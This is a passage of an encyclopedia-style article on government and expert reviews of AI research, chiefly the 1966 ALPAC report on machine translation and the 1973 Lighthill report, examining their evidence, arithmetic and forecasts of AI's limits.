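# Official reviews of AI research and their forecasts of its limits

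## What an official review of AI is and how its forecasts can be checked

An official review of artificial intelligence (AI) is an assessment of AI research that a government, research council or international body commissions, usually because it has a decision to make and cannot judge the field on its own. AI is a loose term for computer systems that do things for which people need perception, learning or reasoning, and researchers have used it for quite different techniques since the 1950s. Reviews of AI research date back to the mid-1960s. Most of them assess what researchers had done and also say something about what machines would not do, and many of those statements are now old enough to check against what happened. Expert reviews are similar, but panels of experts write them without a government client.

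### Who commissions reviews, and for which decisions

The early reviews were meant to inform funding decisions. By 1963 three American agencies, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade. The Foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three for a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and published its findings as *Language and Machines* (1966). It first decided that an agency could justify further spending either on an intellectually challenging field that bore broadly on its mission or on work with a clear promise of early savings, much better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee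 concluded that the agencies had mostly paid in the hope of a practical return, and it studied translation on that basis.

The choice of standard mattered because a project can be poor value to a buyer of translations and still be good science. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, noted a fear that the findings, read in isolation, might end all support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers). Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for the field.

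In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, as the American AI researcher John McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and offered his survey as one lay person's view that might help other lay people on the Council. The survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which the Council published with a reply and comments by four other scientists. Lighthill may not have been fully independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites the historian Jon Agar, who found that Lighthill received quite a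 strong steer about the findings expected of him.

Recent reviews serve governments that have to regulate AI or prepare for its effects. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts, whose first findings are in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it supplies evidence and leaves the choices to governments. The panel says its readers face an evidence dilemma: they need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act on it. Forecasts therefore matter more to a ministry weighing safety rules, which may be unable to wait a year for more evidence, than to a research council unsure about a grant, which often can. The panel's members broadly agreed with the whole text but were not expected to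 endorse every point, so its forecasts are compromises that may match no single member's opinion.

The best-known expert review is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford University administers. Every five years, a standing committee of AI experts has a new panel answer the same questions. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) dates the 127-page third report to 10 November 2026. Such a series is easier to check than a single review because each panel has to compare its answers with the last panel's. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as one of the third panel's conclusions that even five years ago few people predicted where AI would be today.

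### Timeline

In 1966 ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower and more expensive than human translation. Lighthill wrote his survey in July 1972, and the Council published it in 1973. He found that work towards general-purpose machine intelligence had failed, and British support for the field fell and stayed low for almost a decade. Support returned after a review meeting in September 1982, through a government research scheme called the Alvey Programme. Expert committees became common again from 2016, when the first AI100 report and a White House report on AI came out. AI100 published again in 2021 and 2026. International reports began in 2024 with a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, backed by governments that had met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full versions from January 2025. The United Nations panel followed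 in July 2026.

### Search, stored knowledge and learning

Many early AI programs solved problems by search. The programmer described the possible situations and the permitted steps between them, and the program looked for a path from the starting point to the goal. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead, one by each side, means examining 30 × 30 = 900 sequences. Looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000, and six means 729 million. Each further move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further in the same time. Lighthill singled out this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, as the general cause of the field's disappointments. He meant it to cover stores of knowledge as well as games, since the number of ways to combine the items in a store also explodes as the store grows.

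A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts a search down, for instance by ignoring moves that give away the queen for nothing. Lighthill used the word more narrowly, for human knowledge stored in a program. The chess programs of 1972 scored each position with a formula their programmers had built entirely from human knowledge of the game, and they played like decent club players. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, did fairly well because its makers had put a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Lighthill concluded that in such cases people supplied the intelligence and the computer supplied speed and reliability.

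The alternative is learning from data, in which a procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit a large number of examples, so nobody has to write the knowledge in by hand. In 1972 this barely worked. Lighthill thought programs could feasibly learn to recognise words from many different speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. The United Nations panel judged that by 2026 learning had become what modern AI systems have in common. The large ones learn first from human texts, images and computer code, and some learn further by acting in the world or in simulations.

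The same panel distinguishes task-specific AI, which does one job in one domain, from general-purpose AI, which can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. DENDRAL was task-specific. A general-purpose system doesn't need to be programmed separately for each kind of task. This is the kind of AI that reviewers have most often described as far off.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmarks make claims about ability measurable, but they become less useful over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that AI is advancing faster than the tests and that the tests' reliability is increasingly in doubt.

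### Assessments, practical forecasts and claims of principle

Reviewers make three kinds of statement and seldom show where one ends and another begins. An assessment is a judgement of work already done. A practical forecast is a claim that something will not happen by a stated or implied date. A claim of principle is a claim that a kind of system cannot do something, however much time or money is spent on it.

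The National Academy of Sciences committee defined machine translation as going by a fixed procedure from machine-readable text to useful text in another language, with no human translating or editing. It then wrote in one sentence that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, which is an assessment, and that "none is in immediate prospect", which is a forecast. To support the assessment, it could point to a Georgetown University project whose output still needed human correction after eight years of work. Such a record is evidence about the future only as long as the methods stay much the same.

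Lighthill's remark that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" is harder to classify. It is in the present tense and appears in his chapter on past disappointments, so in form it is an assessment. But his readers had to decide on grants and would reasonably have taken it as advice about the years ahead. He gave no date, though elsewhere he declined to speculate past the end of the century, so 2000 is the latest year he can have had in mind.

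He was more exact about general learning systems, writing that it was unrealistic to expect anyone in the 20th century to develop highly generalised systems that could learn or organise themselves over a large body of knowledge. He reported this as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, and contrasted it with letters from scientists he respected, one of whom thought machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. The two forecasts contradicted each other, and both were tied to a date.

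His remarks on feeling are a claim of principle, because more computing power would not make up for a lack of feeling. He wrote that people who are strong in intellect but weak in what he called emotional drives achieve little, and that without the capacity to feel and to relate to others there is "no way of seeing which are the right problems".

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires its exact claim, its date, and an observation that would settle it. A forecast that something will not happen *failed* if somebody did it by the deadline. It *held until its date* if the thing happened later, and it *held* if the deadline has passed and the thing had still not happened by late 2026. It is *untestable* if no observation could settle it, or if people cannot agree on which observation would. A forecast whose deadline has not passed gets no verdict yet. A claim that something is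 impossible in principle has no deadline, so one clear counterexample at any time makes it fail, while the lack of one proves little.

| Statement | Date | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966: no machine translation of general scientific text | "Immediate", so a few years | A program turns ordinary scientific papers into useful English, and nobody edits the result |
| Lighthill, 1972: handwriting is out of reach | 2000 at the latest | A machine reads ordinary people's handwriting well enough for an organisation to rely on it |
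| Lighthill, 1972: no general learning systems | End of 2000 | One system learns from a large body of material and then handles many kinds of task |
| Lighthill, 1972: without feeling, no sense of which problems matter | None | A system without feelings picks out problems that experts agree are worth solving |

The third row is the easiest to complete. Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2000, so Lighthill's forecast held for the period it covered. By 2026, the United Nations panel could describe general-purpose systems that learn from text, images and code and are already in mass use. The last row may prove untestable, because people would have to agree on which problems are worth solving and on whether the machine had feelings.

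The observation that would settle a forecast has to be worded from the reviewer's own text before anyone looks at the outcome. Otherwise a sceptic can make the test harder each time a machine passes it, and an enthusiast can count a laboratory demonstration as practical success. The ALPAC committee guarded against the second error. It granted that several experiments had produced excellent machine output from simple or selected text, but dismissed them as of no practical interest. Similarly, a benchmark score settles a forecast only if the benchmark contains the task the reviewer had in mind.

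Lighthill wrote that software "may" never reproduce the way the nervous system organises itself, a forecast so hedged that no event could contradict it. If he had attached probabilities to this and many other forecasts, readers could check whether the things he thought 20 per cent likely happened about a fifth of the time, but the early reviewers gave no probabilities.

A correct forecast of no change deserves more credit the longer the period it covers. Most things that do not exist will not exist next year either, so such a forecast is nearly always right over a short period. The 28 years between Lighthill's survey and the end of the century were a much harder test.

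A funding review can also help its own forecast come true. If a panel tells a government that a line of research will fail and the government stops funding it, the research may fail for lack of money. Lighthill noted that his readers' decisions could strongly influence the future of the field in Britain, and he tried to describe its prospects worldwide. The Council had no control over American laboratories, so their results are a fairer test of his forecasts than British results are.

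### Right forecasts with wrong reasons, and the reverse

A forecast can be right even if the argument behind it is wrong, so the two have to be checked separately. Lighthill correctly forecast that general learning systems would not arrive before 2000. He argued that the combinatorial explosion would defeat any system that tried to organise itself over a large store of knowledge, and that programs succeeded only when people filled them with detailed knowledge of one subject. The systems that did arrive learned from enormous collections of data. The third AI100 panel, in Smith's summary, credits their main advances to scaling, which means training with more and more computing power and data. Lighthill refused to forecast beyond 2000, but a reader who applied his argument to later years would have forecast wrongly.

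The reverse also happens, and chess supplies a case. No computer can examine every possible game, and anyone who said so in 1972, when masters beat the programs easily, was correct and still is. Someone who went on to predict that no computer would beat the world champion would have been wrong by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Its builders never needed to examine every game. They combined a very fast search with a scoring formula that drew on human knowledge of chess, much the recipe Lighthill had described, on far faster machines. (Lighthill himself made no such prediction.)

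Each reason a review gives for its forecast has to be checked separately, to see whether the obstacle was real and whether a successful system had to overcome it or could avoid it. How much this matters depends on the decision being made. A council allotting grants for the next five years needed only a correct forecast, even if the argument for it was poor, but a council deciding whether to abandon a line of research for good needed the argument to be sound.

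## How the 1966 ALPAC report measured machine translation

ALPAC based its argument mostly on counts of translators, prices per thousand words, and trained readers' ratings of translated sentences. It printed most of these figures in its appendices, so anyone can redo the calculations.

### The committee

The three agencies that funded translation research had set up a joint group to coordinate their spending, and this group wanted outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences appointed seven people to a committee. Besides John Pierce, they were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two people who had worked on machine translation, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Hockett resigned in December 1964, two months before Hamp joined, so only six served at once. In *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report's thirtieth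 anniversary, Hutchins (1996) noted that Hays and Oettinger had left the field disillusioned with its progress. The committee therefore knew the subject but included no active machine translation researcher.

The committee heard from several machine translation researchers, as well as translators, translation agency heads and officials, in four rounds of hearings between June 1964 and March 1965. The list of witnesses includes nobody from Georgetown University, although the committee used Georgetown's output as its first evidence that machine translation did not yet exist. The chairman, John Pierce, submitted the findings in August 1965. Another National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed them the following March, and the report came out in November 1966.

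### Whether anyone needed more translation

Before looking at machines, the committee asked whether the government was short of translations. It found 262 federal translators working in the United States and about 500 other people in Washington registered as looking for translation work. The employment office there had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent texts to specialists working part-time from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

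Forty-five research information centres had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. The committee followed up with them and got 25 replies. Nine centres clearly said they had been short of translators, but seven blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one a lack of qualified people. The committee saw this as a budget problem that no research project could fix.

The ALPAC report also doubted that scientists needed all the translations they already had. About three-quarters of the papers in a leading physics index were in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. American referees who assessed articles from translated Soviet journals would have accepted 76 per cent of the cancer papers but only 31 per cent of the physiology papers and 23 per cent of the biophysics papers. The government spent about $13 million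 a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would pay to mechanise what it called a "small and already economically depressed industry".

The report's evidence on supply is strong, but its evidence on demand has a gap. The committee measured what people asked for at the prices and delays of the time. It knew that requests for one free translation programme were five times what the programme could supply, but dismissed this because people will ask for any amount of a free good. That reasoning is fair, but cheap and fast machine translation might have created demand that a survey in 1964 could not find, and the committee did not try to estimate it.

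### Prices and delays

Federal agencies paid from $9 to $66 per thousand words for translation. The main test of machine translation was at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which ran about 100,000 Russian words a day through an IBM system and had people correct the output, a step called postediting. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little put the cost at $36 per thousand Russian words. The division's own translators cost $40 and its outside contractors $33.

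JPRS charged $16 per thousand English words. A Russian text becomes about 35 per cent longer in English, so this comes to $21.60 per thousand Russian words. The committee wrote that JPRS could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, but by its own conversion the price was 60 per cent of the Air Force's. The Air Force figure left out overheads and equipment, so the true gap was wider. JPRS was also quicker, promising 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days in the Air Force system.

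Computing made up very little of the cost of machine translation, so a faster computer would have saved almost nothing. Typing in the Russian text accounted for 11 per cent of the bill, correcting the output for 31 per cent, and laying out the final pages with their figures and equations for 40 per cent.

To compare all the options, the committee imagined an agency with 50 analysts, each reading 1,000 words of Russian a day for 220 days a year, for a total of 11 million words annually. It offered the resulting estimates "with diffidence".

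| Method | Quality, in the committee's view | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| JPRS | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output, corrected | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | A little over $80,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

The committee preferred machine-aided translation, the method for which it had the least evidence. At offices in Mannheim and Luxembourg, computers printed the technical terms a translator asked for, and people did all the translating. In the Mannheim trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 per cent longer on average than those with one, so the glossary saved about 40 per cent of a translator's time. Those with a glossary also made a third fewer errors. The trial involved only four translators,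 working from English into German. The committee, however, assumed a saving of 50 per cent, based on what the two offices reported.

### Correcting machine output

The committee ran its own trial of postediting. It sent 23 translators two excerpts from a Russian book on cybernetics. They translated the 1,135-word excerpt from scratch and corrected a machine translation of the 765-word excerpt. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found no difference, and one was in between.

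The four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when correcting machine translations than when translating from scratch, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. The committee concluded that postediting wastes a good translator's skill. But some of the difference may be an artefact. Each person did each task once, so someone who happened to translate unusually fast that day would tend to look slower at the next task, whatever it was. Everyone also translated the same excerpt and corrected the same second excerpt, so the trial could not separate the effect of the task from the difficulty of the text.

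The result was a draw, but the committee's main text was less neutral. It quoted at length R. T. Beyer, a translator who had spent at least as long editing machine output as he would have spent translating, and compared it to pidgin English. Hutchins objects that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study.

The committee then asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten translations without knowing where they came from. Five came from JPRS and five from the Air Force division, which supplied four corrected machine translations and one unedited human draft. Of 3,850 points, the JPRS texts scored 2,350 and the Air Force texts 1,500. The unedited draft came last with six of the seven judges, which lowered the Air Force total. A statistical test found that a gap this large could easily arise by chance, with a probability of roughly one in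 ten or more. The main text reports only that the judges preferred JPRS.

### The rating experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll designed one with ALPAC funding. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, started from the view that evaluation must ultimately rest on human judgement. He reasoned that programmers could build any mechanical measure of quality into the translating program, so it would no longer be an independent test.

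John B. Carroll divided translation quality into intelligibility and fidelity. Intelligibility is how much a translated sentence reads like normal, well-edited prose, and fidelity is how accurately it conveys the original meaning. The two are independent in principle, since a clear sentence can still be a wrong translation.

Carroll took four passages from the Russian book *Machine and Thought*, published in Moscow in 1960. They covered the technical basis of cybernetics, its origin, logic, and the features of human behaviour that a machine cannot reproduce. He drew 36 sentences at random from each passage, 144 in all, leaving out any that contained formulas or that one of the translators had carelessly skipped. Each sentence had six English versions: a published human translation, two quick human ones, and the output of three machine programs.

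Two groups of 18 people rated translations of 144 sentences. One group consisted of third-year Harvard students of science and mathematics who had high verbal scores and knew no Russian. The other group could read scientific Russian. Each person rated one version of every sentence, in random order, so nobody compared two versions of the same sentence. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations but not which ones. They timed themselves with stopwatches.

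The ALPAC report measured intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, with a description for each point. A 9 reads like ordinary text, a 5 conveys the general idea only after considerable study, and a 1 is hopelessly unintelligible. Carroll made the scale by sorting about 200 sentences into nine piles that seemed to him equally far apart. He measured fidelity by having raters read the translated sentence, then the original, and mark how much the original added, from 0 for nothing to 9 for a complete change of meaning, so a high mark meant a poor translation. The student raters, who knew no Russian, used a careful English translation by two Harvard specialists in place of the original.

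The students' average marks for intelligibility were 8.30 for the published human translation, 8.21 and 7.36 for the two quick human translations, and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the three machine translations. Each machine translation was significantly worse than each human one. The six translations ranked in almost the same order on fidelity and reading time. They also ranked in almost the same order among readers of Russian, who gave all six slightly better marks but took longer. Scores for individual sentences overlapped considerably, and some machine-translated sentences scored better than some human-translated ones.

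The experiment was careful for its time, and *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) still counts it among the earliest and best-known evaluations of its kind. However, raters saw isolated sentences, so they could not use context to understand a bad one, as a reader of a whole paper could. Carroll accepted this because he thought each sentence should convey its core meaning on its own. The marks also rank translations without showing whether one is good enough to use. An average of 5.7 might be enough for a scientist who only wants to know whether a paper is worth translating properly.

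A study by the American Institutes for Research, which the committee cited, came closer to testing how well people could use translations. It tested their understanding of translated Russian documents. In physics, readers of uncorrected machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Readers of corrected output were 3 per cent less accurate and 11 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

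The committee also printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs", which literally means "sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". Another left many Russian words untranslated. A third printed every possible meaning of a word and left the choice to the reader, so the word for "onion" became "onion/bow".

### What uncorrected output cost its readers

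Uncorrected output was by far the cheapest line in the committee's table, so the committee had to show that it was a false economy. Its argument was that the agency would pay for bad English in its analysts' time. For each thousand words of Russian, it set the saving on translation against the cost of slower reading:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (reader's hourly pay × number of readers × extra hours of reading)

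JPRS charged $21.60 per thousand words for human translation, $13.97 more than the $7.63 cost of machine translation. An analyst's time cost $10 an hour, and reading a thousand words of good English took 0.08 hours. Carroll's readers had taken about twice as long to read machine translations, which adds another 0.08 hours, or 80 cents, for each reader. Machine translation was therefore $13.17 cheaper with one reader and 37 cents cheaper with 17, but 43 cents more expensive with 18.

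One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations. At 175 readers, the formula gives a loss of $126.03 per thousand words. (The committee printed $127.03, and the error carried into its yearly total.) The committee concluded that machine translation was economical only for documents with very few readers, and that there were too few such documents to justify running a computer centre.

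The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on two inputs. The first is the number of readers. The committee assumed that all 175 recipients would read the whole document, though elsewhere in the report it worried about translations that nobody reads. If only ten recipients read all of it, the machine saves nearly $6 per thousand words. The second is the doubled reading time, which came from people who were reading and rating single sentences. With the 21 per cent slowdown that the American Institutes for Research found for whole documents, the break-even point rises from 17 readers to between 65 and 85, depending on whether the figure refers to reading time or reading speed. That is still well short of 175. The formula also favours the machine by leaving out misunderstanding, since people who read the machine's output understood less.

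### The forecast and the recommendations

ALPAC worded its forecast in more than one way. It wrote that no machine translation of general scientific text was in immediate prospect, and also that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It allowed that nobody could rule out sudden success, but called this "very unlikely".

The report's word "predictable" is weaker than it sounds, because it refers to what the committee could foresee in 1966, and the committee did not say how long machines would continue to fail. The term "useful" was also open to dispute at the time. According to Hutchins, the Georgetown project had already installed working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at the European atomic agency's laboratories in Italy.

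The committee's findings did not rule out machine translation in principle. The committee quoted Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical. He thought the field had hit a semantic barrier, because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it properly, and nobody knew how long that would take. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had similarly argued that choosing the right word can require knowledge of the world. The committee agreed with Yngve that research should continue for the sake of science, but not in the hope of better translations soon. This practical forecast held for the next few years, and the systems that overturned it came decades later.

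The recommendations follow from this split. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and wanted specialists to judge proposals on their scientific worth, not on whether the work would help practical translation. It credited translation research with a large effect on linguistics. Ten years earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences have only one grammatical structure, and programs that listed every possible structure helped show otherwise.

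The ALPAC report recommended modest practical studies of translation itself, covering ways to measure quality, the speed and cost of different methods, the causes of delay, better reference works, and whether anyone read the translations. The committee declined to name a total budget, but wanted the money spent "hardheadedly" on short-range goals.

The agencies had spent an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation over the decade, and Pierce separately proposed a larger yearly sum for computational linguistics. On paper, then, ALPAC proposed to move the money to a different kind of research and possibly to increase it.

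### Objections

Hutchins's main objection is that the committee looked only at translation from Russian into English for American scientists and government agencies, ignoring other languages and the needs of commerce and industry in an increasingly international economy. He thinks this reinforced an English-centred outlook in American research while work continued in Europe and Japan. The committee's defence is that three government agencies had asked for advice about their own spending, and most of the translation they bought was from Russian into English. It also conceded that its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need. But readers took its findings about one market as a verdict on the technology, and the committee did little to prevent that.

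The committee also compared the four systems' output with sentences from Georgetown and IBM's public demonstration in January 1954, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw. The demonstration program handled only sentences chosen for it, and had 250 words and six rules of grammar, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The later systems had to translate text that had not been chosen for them, and their dictionaries could not be updated first. The committee did not mention that two of the four were still experimental.

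The comparison is worthless as a measure of progress. The committee used it mainly to argue, correctly, that early results on simple text had been "deceptively encouraging". The ratings and prices support its case against the later systems even without the 1954 sentences. Hutchins himself agrees that the quality was poor and that scepticism was justified.

### What happened to the money

An appendix lists what the agencies had spent on machine translation research, in some cases from as early as 1953.

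| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Air Force | $9,613,000 |
| Army | $1,322,000 |
| Navy | $971,600 |
| National Science Foundation | $6,585,227 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | $1,314,869 |
| Total | $19,806,696 |

The committee rounded its total for US government spending on machine translation research to $20 million, which became one of the report's most quoted figures. Hutchins thinks it is too high. The total includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for conferences, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1,362,200 for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that even then hardly counted as translation research. He also suspects that up to two-thirds of the Air Force money went on computer equipment. He estimates the total at $12 to $13 million, which is still a lot for what the agencies got.

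Details in Hutchins's account make the ALPAC report look less decisive than is usually claimed, though he agrees that it ended large-scale American support for machine translation for some twenty years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, before the committee existed, then jumped to just over $2 million in 1964 and fell back to $680,000 a year later. After the report, Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the Texas project started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

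Sponsors were losing patience well before the ALPAC report appeared, so it cannot have started the decline of machine translation research, but it probably did a good deal to prevent a recovery. The National Academy of Sciences printed it three times in 13 months. By 1967, a summary by the machine translation researcher Szanser already omitted the second half of its advice, which was to support improvements in translation. Szanser (1967) described the advice as an end to machine translation funding on the existing scale, with limited research in computational linguistics to continue. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was almost shameful. As late as 1984, a conference of computational linguists held a panel on when the next ALPAC report was due.

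## How the 1973 Lighthill report judged AI

Sir James Lighthill read papers, talked and wrote to researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view" of the field. He took no measurements of his own, whereas the ALPAC committee had priced translations and tested readers. He named about fifty people whose work or comments had informed him but cited hardly any papers, so readers cannot trace most of his judgements back to the evidence. They can check his reasoning, especially how he divided up the field and his mathematical argument about search.

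### The commission

Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh was pressing the Science Research Council to buy a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the US used. The Council was worried about the cost, according to the Royal Society, and quarrels inside the Edinburgh department added to its doubts. The Council's head, Brian Flowers, was writing to Lighthill by September 1971. Lighthill had earlier run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aircraft research centre. He spent 39 full days on the review and charged £491.40.

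The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew these details from Lighthill's papers. Agar attributes the verdict both to the Council's steer and to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. Given that belief, Lighthill would probably have judged AI research done for its own sake harshly even without the steer. The steer therefore casts doubt on his independence but doesn't show that the Council dictated the result.

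The Council also received contrary advice. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals working for its Computing Science Committee recommended special encouragement for the machine side of AI. Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh group, emphasized this recommendation in his published reply to Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another Edinburgh scientist, criticized the panel for grouping several unrelated topics together only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought.

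Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the United States had pioneered the subject and supported at least twenty times as much of it as Britain. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson and others appeared in the list of names only because Lighthill had read their work. The contacts that Agar names from Lighthill's planning list all worked at British institutions, which fits the complaint.

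The omission affected at least one of Lighthill's findings. He wrote that reports from the world's centres for robot research were "all disenchanting". Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest of the replies, said that a visit to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would soon dispel the impression that researchers had lost heart. Researchers' enthusiasm is poor evidence of progress, but Lighthill was using their mood as evidence without having sampled it where most of the work was going on.

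### Three categories and a bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for particular jobs, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products, proving theorems and working out chemical structures. Category C used computers to build and test theories about the central nervous system and the psychology of sight, memory and language.

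Category B lay between categories A and C. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defined a robot, unusually, as a device that mimics some human functions without trying to replace people in useful work. By this definition, a chess program was a robot, and so was a program that moved imaginary blocks about on a table, but a welding machine in a car factory was not. Lighthill thought work in category B had to be justified by what it contributed to the other two categories.

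The case for treating AI as a single subject therefore depended on category B being productive, and Lighthill found that B had produced the least. Automation (A) and brain research (C) shared some vocabulary, such as "pattern recognition" and "learning", but an engineer who wants a machine to read postcodes doesn't need to know how the brain reads them. Lighthill thought A was closer to control engineering, and C to biology, than they were to each other. If there were only A and C, the Council could fund them separately, and there would be no reason to have university departments of AI.

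Lighthill's reasons for doubting robot research went beyond science. He suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children, though he called the idea highly uncertain. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work.

Lighthill sorted research by its purpose, which made it easy for category B to look unproductive. When basic work proved useful for automation or psychology, he could credit the result to A or C. Sutherland suspected that he had done so, since Lighthill named few of the people he thought worked in B. Sutherland argued that nearly all the new ideas in AI, including the list-processing languages that let programs handle symbols as well as numbers, had come out of B and spread to the other two categories. Lighthill had listed these languages as a benefit from work in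 A "and from associated work in category B".

The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, rejected the claim that AI deserved the credit for such ideas. Programmers had long used backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another. Needham had also learned sixteen years earlier, while working on language, that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Sutherland had presented this as a recent insight of AI. Needham accepted that AI researchers had packaged such ideas attractively, but thought it a great mistake to suppose they had invented them.

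Agar found it ironic that Michie had drawn almost the same map as Lighthill's in a report to the Council on the state of computing research in 1964. Michie's map was a dumbbell with automation at one end and brain research at the other, joined by a bar that he labelled with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly. The bar represented a channel of communication, and Lighthill asked whether anything useful was passing along it.

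### Whether basic AI research was a subject

Sutherland kept Lighthill's letter B but said it should stand for basic research. He wrote that its aim was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and discover the general principles behind them. An engineer in category A wants the cheapest solution, which may not help explain intelligence. A researcher in C has to reproduce the weaknesses of real brains, such as the limit of about seven items in human short-term memory, which someone studying intelligence in general can ignore. Sutherland noted that Lighthill had given no reason why such research was not worth doing for its own sake.

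McCarthy, at Stanford, made a similar argument. He held that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independent of any application and of how people or animals solve problems. He reasoned that the process of solving a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of nerve cells or transistors.

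Michie compared robots with wind tunnels. Aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight, and wind tunnels are only equipment for testing it. Similarly, he argued, the bridge between A and C was a theory of intelligence, and robots were its test equipment. But he admitted that the theory was still primitive.

Longuet-Higgins mostly sided with Lighthill on technology. He thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about the human mind, but objected that Lighthill gave more weight to the brain's hardware than to its software. A theory of how people understand a sentence can be written as a program, and running it quickly exposes the theory's defects. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for a subject that would combine mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology. He also sympathised with Sutherland's version of B, because reading an aunt's handwriting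 and planning chess strategy both seemed to need the same ability to combine a wide range of knowledge at once.

Needham doubted there were many general principles to find. He thought "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities, and warned the Council against either cutting all work that carried the label or giving such work privileged access to money.

Lighthill's critics were right that his definitions ruled out AI as a subject before he judged it. A council could accept this and still ask how much funding a subject with little established theory deserved, and the critics had less to say about that. McCarthy, one of the critics, called AI research "only moderately successful".

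### The evidence in each field

Lighthill judged category A against what conventional engineering had achieved in the same years. His best example was a system from the British firm Smith's Aviation that landed large aircraft using conventional control methods. It performed better than human pilots, and the air safety authority had certified it after requiring a failure rate below one in ten million. He also cited a company whose conventional programs measured metal grains and blood cells in microscope images.

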